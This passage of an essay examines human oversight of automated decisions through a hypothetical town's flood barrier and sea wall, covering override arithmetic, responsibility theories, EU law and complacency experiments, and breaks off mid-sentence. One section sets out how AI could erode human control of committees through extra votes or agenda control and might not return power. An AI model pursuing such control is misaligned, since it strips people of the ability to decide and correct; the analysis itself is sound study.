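Over 1,000 high tides, or a little under a year and a half, software that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 errors on its own. If the officer catches 60% of them, she corrects 30 and leaves 20. If she also overrides 5% of the 950 right recommendations, she adds 47.5 errors on average, and the total rises from 50 to 67.5. If she overrides only 2% of the right ones, she adds 19, and the total falls from 50 to 39.

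The condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. In the first case, 30 of 77.5 are right (39%), and in the second, 30 of 49 (61%). The council can check the share of correct overrides from its records.

The better the software, the harder the condition is to meet:

| Software's error rate (p) | Errors in 1,000 cases without an overseer | d must exceed f by a factor of | Highest f she can afford if d is 60% |
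|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 0.06% |

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they usually aren't. Leaving the gates open in a surge does far more harm than closing them on a calm night. If the officer catches missed surges but adds some needless closures, she can be worth having even though she raises the number of errors. In the case where errors rise to 67.5, she would still be worth having if each error she caught was about 1.6 times as harmful as each one she added.

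Planning decisions have more than two options, which makes the condition stricter. An official may correctly reject the two-metre wall but then choose the barrier, when buying out the lowest streets would have been best. Her override replaces one error with another, so d should count only overrides that end in a good choice.

Under deep uncertainty, the larger problem is that nobody knows p, the software's error rate, for conditions in which it has never been used. An officer who catches 60% of the software's errors and overrides 2% of its correct recommendations reduces the total number of errors only if p is above about 3.2%. Suppose p is 1% for ten quiet years. In every 1,000 tides, she turns 10 errors into about 24, and a council that studied the records would have good reason to remove her. If the storms then change and p rises to 10%, keeping her would have cut 100 errors to 58. Nobody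 can tell in advance whether p will be above or below 3.2%, and her own rates may also change, because weather that makes the software less accurate may do the same to her.

### Why good systems are hard to oversee

The values of d and f, treated so far as fixed, depend on how an overseer weighs evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until it justifies stepping in. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how reliable the system is.

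Suppose the officer sees a gauge reading that is twelve times as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, that reading raises the chance of an error to 75%, and she should override. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 39%, and she should follow it. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 11%, and an override would be justified only if the reading were more than 99 times as likely when the software is wrong. A glance at a gauge seldom gives evidence that strong.

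An officer who reasons correctly about a very reliable system will therefore hardly ever override it, so she adds little. She will let most of its errors through, even though each decision to defer was sensible. An officer who trusts her own reading too much will make the pair perform worse than the software alone. Gaube and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger and colleagues, say that overseers both miss wrong outputs and introduce errors of their own.

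Checking also takes time. If each check lasts ten minutes, 1,000 tides take about 167 hours. With a 5% error rate and 60% detection, the officer finds an error about every five and a half hours. With a 1% error rate, she finds one every 28 hours or so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that turning to other tasks is rational when a system works reliably. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

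### When a better system makes people try less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this loss of effort in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation must pick one of several projects without knowing which is good. An AI finds the organisation's best project with probability E. An employee can also investigate, and she learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which is her level of effort. She dislikes effort, and dislikes each extra unit more than the last. If neither she nor the AI finds anything, the organisation does nothing and gains nothing.

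In the simplest version, the employee and the organisation want the same project, the AI has the final say, and effort e lowers her payoff by e²/2. Her work matters only if the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − E, so she sets her effort at 1 − E. If a good project is worth 1, the organisation can expect E + (1 − E)². Without an AI it gets 1, because she always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, it gets 0.75. Even with an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, it gets only 0.91, because her search effort falls to 0.1.

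That version is favourable to the employee. If her favourite project is worth only 0.8 to the organisation, the AI starts to help once it succeeds more than 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI always helps if people's effort falls slowly enough as the AI improves, or if their aims are far enough from the organisation's.

Giving the employee the final say makes her try harder, because the AI's choice can no longer displace hers. Suppose the AI's choice is worth half as much to her as her own, and the AI succeeds half the time. Her effort is then 0.75 if she decides and 0.5 if the AI does. The organisation has to weigh that extra effort against the risk that she picks what suits her rather than the organisation.

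Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this trade-off. An organisation may want the best available AI, either to replace people or to assist people who make the final decision. But if people's effort depends strongly on the AI's quality, the organisation may prefer an "unreliable" AI that is worse than it could be, so that people keep working. Or it may leave the decision to people and choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations they dislike enough to look for a better option themselves.

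Bainbridge had already warned against a similar idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Her objection looks stronger for a flood barrier, where the council would have to allow real floods to keep people attentive. The model also assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is, which nobody knows under deep uncertainty. In the model's basic form, the AI either finds the right project or finds nothing, so it never misleads anyone. The model therefore explains why people stop looking for their own answers, but it is less useful for explaining why they accept wrong ones.

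### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Choosing a sea defence is a harder test of these conditions than their examples, which are mostly fast or repeated decisions, such as stopping a factory robot or reviewing university applications.

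Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The official's right to object is a pseudo-option if the council has already signed the construction contract when she receives the model's ranking. She still has causal power if objecting would lose the town a government grant, because their definition counts unattractive options as real. A long-range decision can therefore meet this condition only if the official is involved while the list of options is still open.

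Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. This condition is the hardest to meet for the sea wall, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. But Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the purpose. An official who knows which combination of sea-level rise and new building would make the low dike inadequate may know enough to demand a plan for that case. She also needs to know what the modellers left out.

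The third condition, self-control, means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Sterz and colleagues worry about exhausted overseers and about jobs so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Officials with months to decide can manage fatigue and boredom. Their difficulty is following through, because a later council may ignore the trigger they set. The definition describes one person at one time, but an adaptive plan has a succession of overseers who may never meet.

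An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Sterz and colleagues warn about conflicting roles, such as those of a manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and correct the hiring software's unfairness. An official who commissioned the flood model, and whose mayor promised a wall before the election, has a similar conflict when she reviews the ranking. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people who must report every override may let outputs stand if they would struggle to argue against them. A council that asks for reasons only when officials depart from the model gives them the same motive to agree with it.

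The four conditions help explain why a particular overseer is useless. They are less useful for predicting whether she will do more good than harm, because that depends largely on what counts as "sufficient" knowledge. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this vague because a factory and a court have different needs. The council can partly fill the gap for the barrier by counting right and wrong overrides, but it can't do the same for the sea wall, where it has only one case.

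### Oversight in several layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a week-long seminar in Germany in 2025. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, adopts the same four conditions. The 2026 framework keeps much of their content but shifts the focus from the individual overseer to the whole arrangement around her. It also measures effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

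Gaube and colleagues separate the task from its oversight. In their hospital example, the task layer includes the software that checks brain scans for bleeding and the doctors who use it. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if they are able to act and a suitable action is feasible at the time. Lapses of attention now come under detection, and willingness to act comes under the ability to intervene, instead of under separate headings for self-control and fitting intentions.

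Oversight can operate on at least three levels. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers look at many outputs together and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

Oversight at the systemic level can partly address a jump in the error rate. An officer on one night sees one recommendation, and one wrong forecast tells her little about the rate. A colleague who counts errors over 100 high tides, or about seven weeks, learns much more. The chance of five or more errors in that period is less than 0.5% if the software is still wrong 1% of the time, but about 98% if the rate has jumped to 10%. These figures assume that errors are independent, though one long storm could produce several together. The colleague cannot prevent the first few errors, but she can tell the officer to trust the software less. For the sea wall,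 the nearest equivalent is monitoring the signposts in an adaptive plan.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave oversight to the other. They were testing whether their own template was feasible and useful, so these trials do not show that organisations using it prevent more harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be impossible where many AI systems interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

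### When people still vote but no longer decide

Committees make many long-range decisions, and a committee can lose control without any one member yielding it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree, and it is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

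An invented example shows how these measures work. Three councillors decide on flood defences by majority vote. The council then gives the planning software a vote, and later more votes, all of which the software always casts the same way.

| Software's votes | Votes needed to win | Minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 3 | Any two councillors |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | All three councillors, or any two with the software |
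| 2 | 3 of 5 | All three councillors, or any one with the software |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | Any one councillor with the software |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | The software alone |

Each step gives the software one more vote, and all three councillors vote throughout. Once the software has three votes, the councillors can no longer decide anything without it, even unanimously. Once it has four, their votes make no difference. Moon and Boudreaux call this a terminal state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

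This route is what they call AI enfranchisement. Another is disenfranchisement, in which an organisation simply removes people from decisions. The third, agenda control, requires no vote at all. Suppose the councillors rank three options as follows:

- Councillor A: barrier, wall, buyout
- Councillor B: wall, buyout, barrier
- Councillor C: buyout, barrier, wall

In head-to-head votes, the barrier beats the wall, the wall beats the buyout, and the buyout beats the barrier, each by two to one. If the software picks which two options reach the committee, it determines the winner, even though only the councillors vote and they vote freely. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people would not know which options the AI had excluded.

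The measures describe who can decide, but a committee's rules may not show this accurately. If two of the three councillors always vote as the software advises, the software controls the result even in the first row of the table, where it has no vote. The number of decisive coalitions means little without knowing who is in them, since a single decisive coalition could consist of one powerful mayor. The measures also do not show whether the decisions got worse. Software with four votes might choose better flood defences than the councillors did, and people would have to judge whether that was worth the loss of control.

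The arithmetic also does not make the loss permanent. In the example, a national parliament could take the software's votes away. Boudreaux gives practical reasons for expecting the loss to be irreversible: AI systems in control might not return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from many institutions would be costly. The second reason is Bainbridge's skill problem on a larger scale. The likelihood of these outcomes remains an empirical question.

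Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it may mean that people have stopped thinking or that the system has improved. If software is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect overseer would override it in 1% of cases, but so would someone who picked 1% of cases at random.

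## How theory and law divide responsibility

If a council can't tell from the number of overrides whether an overseer was careful, it will also struggle to say who was at fault after a flood. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to be at fault when a learning machine makes a mistake. Legislators have begun to assign duties in advance, so that courts and regulators can at least ask who failed to carry out theirs.

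### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. He started from the ordinary rule that people answer for what a machine does only if they know roughly how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a simple pump meets this condition because she decided what the pump would do. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do years later. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

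Suppose the barrier software retrains itself each spring on the previous winter's tides. After several calm years, it has learned to discount a gauge that used to give false alarms. One night the gauge correctly indicates a dangerously high tide, but the software discounts the reading and leaves the gates open. No programmer wrote the rule that caused the error, and the duty officer had no way of seeing that rule.

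The usual reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design the technology and whom they make answerable for its results. An inquiry could trace the flood to the engineer who let the software retrain without a check, the manager who bought it, or the official who assigned one officer to the night shift. None of them could have predicted this error, but they all knew that a learning system would make some errors nobody could predict. Keepers of dangerous animals are in a similar position, and people have long held them responsible.

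This reply works well for assigning duties, such as repairing the damage and changing the software, but less well for assigning blame. The engineer may have tested the software as thoroughly as anyone knew how, and the manager may have had good reasons to buy it. If so, tracing the flood to their choices does not show that either of them behaved badly. A defender of Matthias would call this lack of anyone to blame a gap. A critic would say that some harms are nobody's fault, as when a storm kills a careful sailor, and that such cases leave no gap. They disagree about whether harm from a machine that people built warrants blame in a way that harm from a storm does not, and a more thorough inquiry could not settle that.

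Deep uncertainty makes it harder to say what people should have foreseen. Nobody can know which storms will arrive in 2060, but planners can know that the software will eventually be used in conditions unlike its training data. An adaptive plan records in advance what counts as a warning (a trigger) and who must respond, so a council that ignored its own trigger has less excuse than one that never had one.

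### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is sometimes hard to assign because too many people contributed to the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials shape a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

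A sea wall could involve more people than most software does. In a hypothetical case, a climate scientist supplies the range of sea-level rise, and a consultant drops the link between the substation and the pumps so that the model runs faster. An official decides how much flood damage counts as failure, and the councillors vote. Fifteen years later another council allows houses behind the wall, and the next council puts off a decision when the sea reaches the trigger level. If the area then floods, each of these people could truthfully say that the flood would have been smaller, or would not have happened, if someone else had acted differently, though some of them may have died before anyone asks.

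One formal model gives each person a responsibility score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's action decisive. Douer and Meyer (2018) describe this model in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* before proposing their own measure. If seven councillors choose the wrong wall by four votes to three, each of the four could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the vote is seven to nil, three others would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so N is 3 and each councillor scores 1/4.

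The scores add up to 4 in the first case and 1.75 in the second, rather than to 1, so nobody could use them to divide up a bill for compensation. They also give councillors a reason to want a unanimous vote when they suspect a plan is bad. Douer and Meyer set the model aside because it applies to one known set of past actions. A designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average over future events.

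### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps. The term "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control but did not agree on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for it.

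The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The council wants the gates shut in a surge, but never on a ship. Software that measures the tide but cannot detect ships fails to track the second reason. Having an officer press a button before each closure does not fix this if she cannot see the channel either. Software that also detected ships reliably might track the council's reasons without a human operator.

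The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must both understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. A mayor who accepts full responsibility for software she does not understand meets only one, as does a programmer who fully understands the software but regards floods as the client's problem.

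Tracking is hard to apply when people want incompatible things. The hotel owners want to keep the beach and the families in the low streets want their homes kept dry, so the council must first decide whose reasons the system should follow. Disagreement over values is part of the definition of deep uncertainty, so this political step will often be the hardest. Tracing becomes harder over time, because the official who understood the flood model may retire long before the wall fails, and her successor may not understand it.

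Douer and Meyer start instead from the premise that control is meaningful only if the person has some causal responsibility for the outcome. On their view, an officer who never affects how a barrier runs does not meaningfully control it, even if it runs well. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the people who designed the barrier may still control it. The choice between these views affects whether the council should spend money on giving the officer more to do or on getting the design right.

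### The moral crumple zone

If neither is done, the officer tends to end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame, which "protects the integrity of the technological system", as the EDPS quotes Elish. Elish drew the idea from accidents in fields such as aviation, where machines had largely taken over control but the public still thought the person at the controls was in charge.

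Matthias worried that nobody could be blamed, while Elish worried that the wrong person would be. Both problems can arise from the same flood. If investigators cannot establish who was responsible for what the software learned, they can still blame the duty officer, because the shift record identifies her and she had a stop button.

A few selected accidents can show that some operators are crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over, but not how often this happens. Not every operator who takes the blame is a crumple zone. An officer who slept through forty minutes' warning had real control and did not use it. Another officer might get two minutes' warning for gates that take twenty minutes to close. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator must estimate how much difference each officer could have made.

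### A measure of causal responsibility

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer such an estimate for people who work with automation. Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. For a system that makes a recommendation and leaves the final action to a person, the measure is

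responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action taken and Y is the system's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before the output is known, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known. The ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is the share of uncertainty about the action that the output leaves unexplained. Douer and Meyer attribute this share to the person. It is 0 if the output determines the action and 1 if the two are independent.

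Suppose the barrier software recommends closing the gates half the time, and the duty officer follows it 90% of the time, departing from it at random. The gates then close in half of all cases, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 90% chance of one action and a 10% chance of the other. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits

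Dividing by one bit gives a score of 0.47. Other habits give other scores:

| What the officer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 |
| Follows it 99% of the time | 0.08 |
| Follows it 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| Follows it 75% of the time | 0.81 |
| Follows it 50% of the time, as if tossing a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The score rises quickly because even rare departures make the action much less predictable. The score also depends on how often the software recommends each action. If it recommends closing the gates only 10% of the time and the officer again follows it in 90% of cases, the gates close 18% of the time. H(Z) falls to 0.68 bits while H(Z|Y) stays at 0.47, so her score rises to 0.69 even though she follows the software just as often as before.

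Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imagined weapon system in which a machine and an operator both try to tell targets from harmless objects. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the machine was. Her score fell below 20% if the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling the two apart, and was close to zero if it was more than three times as good, even though she always had the final say. They concluded that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because it may add a person who hardly affects what happens.

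The operator's score was higher when the machine was set to weigh mistakes differently than she did. With a machine three times as good as she was, her score was below 10% if the two weighed mistakes alike, and between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for attacking differed by a factor of more than ten. This is because a rational operator relies less on advice that reflects priorities she does not share. For the same reason, a duty officer who cares far more about missed surges than the software's maker did would have a higher score.

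The measure depends on stable probabilities, which limits its use under deep uncertainty. It assumes that the person, the machine and their surroundings will keep behaving as past records show. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score as conditions change and testing how sensitive it is to the assumptions. The council could do this for the barrier after a few winters, but not for the sea wall, because it chooses the wall only once. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the same model, describes itself as an initial step and leaves more complex kinds of automation to later work.

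### Why a low score does not settle blame

One reason for caution is that the formula measures how unpredictable a person's actions are once the system's output is known, which is a good guide to her contribution only if she has reasons for departing from the software. In the table, an officer who tosses a coin scores 1, while one who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do. Yet the second officer determines what happens to the gates as completely as anyone could.

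The score also does not distinguish between an officer who checks the gauge every night and finds that the software is right and one who always agrees with the software without checking. Both score 0, but on a night when the software is wrong, only the second deserves blame for not checking. If courts treated a low score as an excuse, officers could most easily protect themselves by approving everything.

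The score is also an average over many decisions, while blame usually concerns a single one. Suppose the machine's recommendations split evenly between two options and an officer overrides one in a thousand. She scores about 0.01, even if that one override saved the town. Finally, the measure assigns the rest of the uncertainty to the machine, although engineers chose its sensors and a manager chose to buy it. A low score for the officer is therefore a reason to examine the engineers' and manager's choices next.

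Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role, moral and legal responsibility. They hope the measure will expose cases in which the law holds someone fully liable for an outcome she barely influenced. It suits that use because it can challenge the assumption that the officer could have stopped the flood. An inquiry would still have to ask what her duties were and whether she carried them out. How responsible people feel is a separate question. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) also ask whether the model predicts how people behave.

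### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Its oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to hire staff or decide who receives welfare benefits.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These abilities cover much of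 what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. The article does not address an overseer's intentions, and it addresses her self-control only through the requirement on automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months may be enough to investigate a rejected job application, but a council that kept its logs only that long could not reconstruct a decision whose effects took years to appear.

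Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, and how hard a duty of awareness is to enforce. A provider can add a warning to the screen and a paragraph to the manual, but whether the officer then checks the gauge depends largely on her workload, how many false alarms she gets, and how colleagues who overrode the software were treated. The deployer controls most of these conditions. Article 26 requires it to give her authority and support, but leaves it free to organise her work.

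An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have begun to apply. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A system already in use by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. The postponement did not change the substance of the deployer's duty, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)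 notes that organisations must still make sure their overseers are competent.

These rules, the EU's most detailed on human oversight, may not apply to the town's largest decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in critical infrastructure as an example of a high-risk use. But the annex, as adopted in 2024, lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention flood defences, so lawyers could argue over whether the barrier is covered. The consultant's simulation may not count as AI either, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

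### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

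Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

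In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it to decide on the loan. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the bank making the formal decision could not explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain it but would not count as having made a decision.

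Suppose the town hires a company to rank households for the buyout of the low streets, and an official makes offers from the top of the list without much thought. By similar reasoning, the ranking might count as the decision, and the company might have to answer for it. The EDPS takes a similar view of officials who defer to a machine, although it says its paper offers no legal interpretation. Article 22 would not help anyone challenge the height of the wall, because that decision does not concern any individual's data.

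### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act provides for fines for breaches but does not compensate flooded householders. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive may help some of them. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely.

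The directive offers some protection against moral crumple zones. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If defective barrier software failed to warn of a surge and the duty officer failed to notice, the manufacturer could not reduce a householder's compensation by blaming the officer. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update within its control, which matters for software that must keep working as sea conditions change.

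The directive helps much less when harm takes decades to appear. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that emerge slowly. If a faulty flood model leads the town to build too low a wall in 2027 and the sea comes over it in 2060, the householders will be decades too late to claim. The directive also does not cover a council that used sound software badly. In that case, the householders would have to rely on national law and may need to prove negligence.

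### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by promising that a person will check its output. If harm follows, the agency can blame that person.

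Green would require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the case before the system went into use. This shifts the burden from the caseworker to the agency, which has more time and more power to reject the software.

A more recent critique, *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), compares the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to the greenwashing of polluting products. It traces the loop to the remote control of machines, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back. Most deployed decision systems have no such return path. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague receives information but does not normally have to act. A company can use the phrase to suggest that someone has control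 when it has only arranged for that person to be informed.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that a proposed EU directive gave companies an incentive to claim a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. The directive, since withdrawn, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the draft left out systems in which a human played a role. Their paper is an argument about terminology and does not measure how often the label is empty. They plan to survey and observe people who serve as the human in the loop, which would show how much of the criticism is fair.

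There is still a good case for keeping oversight rules. Without them, a council could lawfully install barrier software that nobody can stop. The rules also make responsibility easier to test in court. A judge may find it hard to decide whether an officer was morally to blame, but can ask whether she was trained, had authority to override the software, and had a stop button that worked. If any answer is no, the provider or deployer is responsible for the failure, which is the opposite of what Green fears. But this depends on courts and regulators asking those questions before they ask what the officer did wrong.

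Deep uncertainty is another reason a council needs both Green's review and the overseer. The review takes place before a system goes into use and has to rely on evidence from past conditions, so the barrier software could have passed it on the strength of ten quiet years. Someone still has to notice when the storms change. Green's strongest point holds even so, because a promise of oversight is no reason to approve software that failed the review.

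Rules about overseers may also do little for the people the decision affects. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that debates about oversight usually centre on the professional who uses the system, although the person subject to the decision also needs to be able to understand, question and reshape it. Article 14 also focuses on the professional. A family in the low streets gains little from a well-designed override button if nobody at the council has to listen to them.

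### What the EU's data protection supervisor advises

The EDPS agrees with much of Green's argument. In its guidance, it warns against treating overseers as a safety net for a poor algorithm, and it wants institutions to review systems before they go into use. It also thinks systems that violate the law or fundamental rights should be banned outright, since a reviewer cannot repair them case by case.

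For systems that do go into use, the EDPS recommends an approach that Johann Laux calls institutionalised distrust. An organisation designs its procedures on the assumption that its overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or too close to the people they check. It justifies each system in a written report, rotates overseers, has several people share important decisions, and keeps each body's powers narrow. People can challenge the results in court, and the organisation publishes its tests of how well the oversight works. The town could apply most of this to its flood model as well as to the barrier, for example by having a different consultant review the model every few years. The EDPS mentions a study suggesting that the approach may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, and Laux does not claim that it would remove all risk.

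The EDPS wants investigators of an incident to examine the overseer's working conditions before they judge what she did. If a controller missed a critical alert, investigators should ask why so many alerts reached her at once and whether the procedures gave her enough guidance. In the town, they would first ask why the alarm came too late for anyone to close the gates.

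## Experiments on complacency and over-reliance

Whether the officer would have noticed the fault without an alarm depends on how people generally behave when they work with a machine that usually works, which experimenters can test. They began around 1990 with volunteers in simple flight simulators and later studied physicians, whose answers they could compare with known diagnoses.

### Constant and varying reliability

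Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, claimed to provide the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 volunteers flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The system caught a constant share of faults for some volunteers and a share that changed every ten minutes for others.

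The volunteers found about 82% of the faults that the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught faults very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do.

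*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report by the same group, describes an experiment of this design with 24 adults in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the system caught either 14 or nine. Volunteers' performance depended on whether that number stayed the same, but among those for whom it did, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 14 or nine. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a complete failure. The volunteers who were used to constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but never as many as those who were used to varying reliability.

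Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a device if it behaves the same way each time they use it. If so, people would be less inclined to check barrier software that performed consistently, even if it performed only moderately well. But the experimenters had told the volunteers to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. The system also missed at least one fault in eight, which no council would tolerate in a flood barrier. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the danger might persist with a system that was 99% reliable, but they did not test one.

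### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In a simulated flight, 80 students had to keep a target centred while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters said that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

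The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a false prompt for another six. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the average scores:

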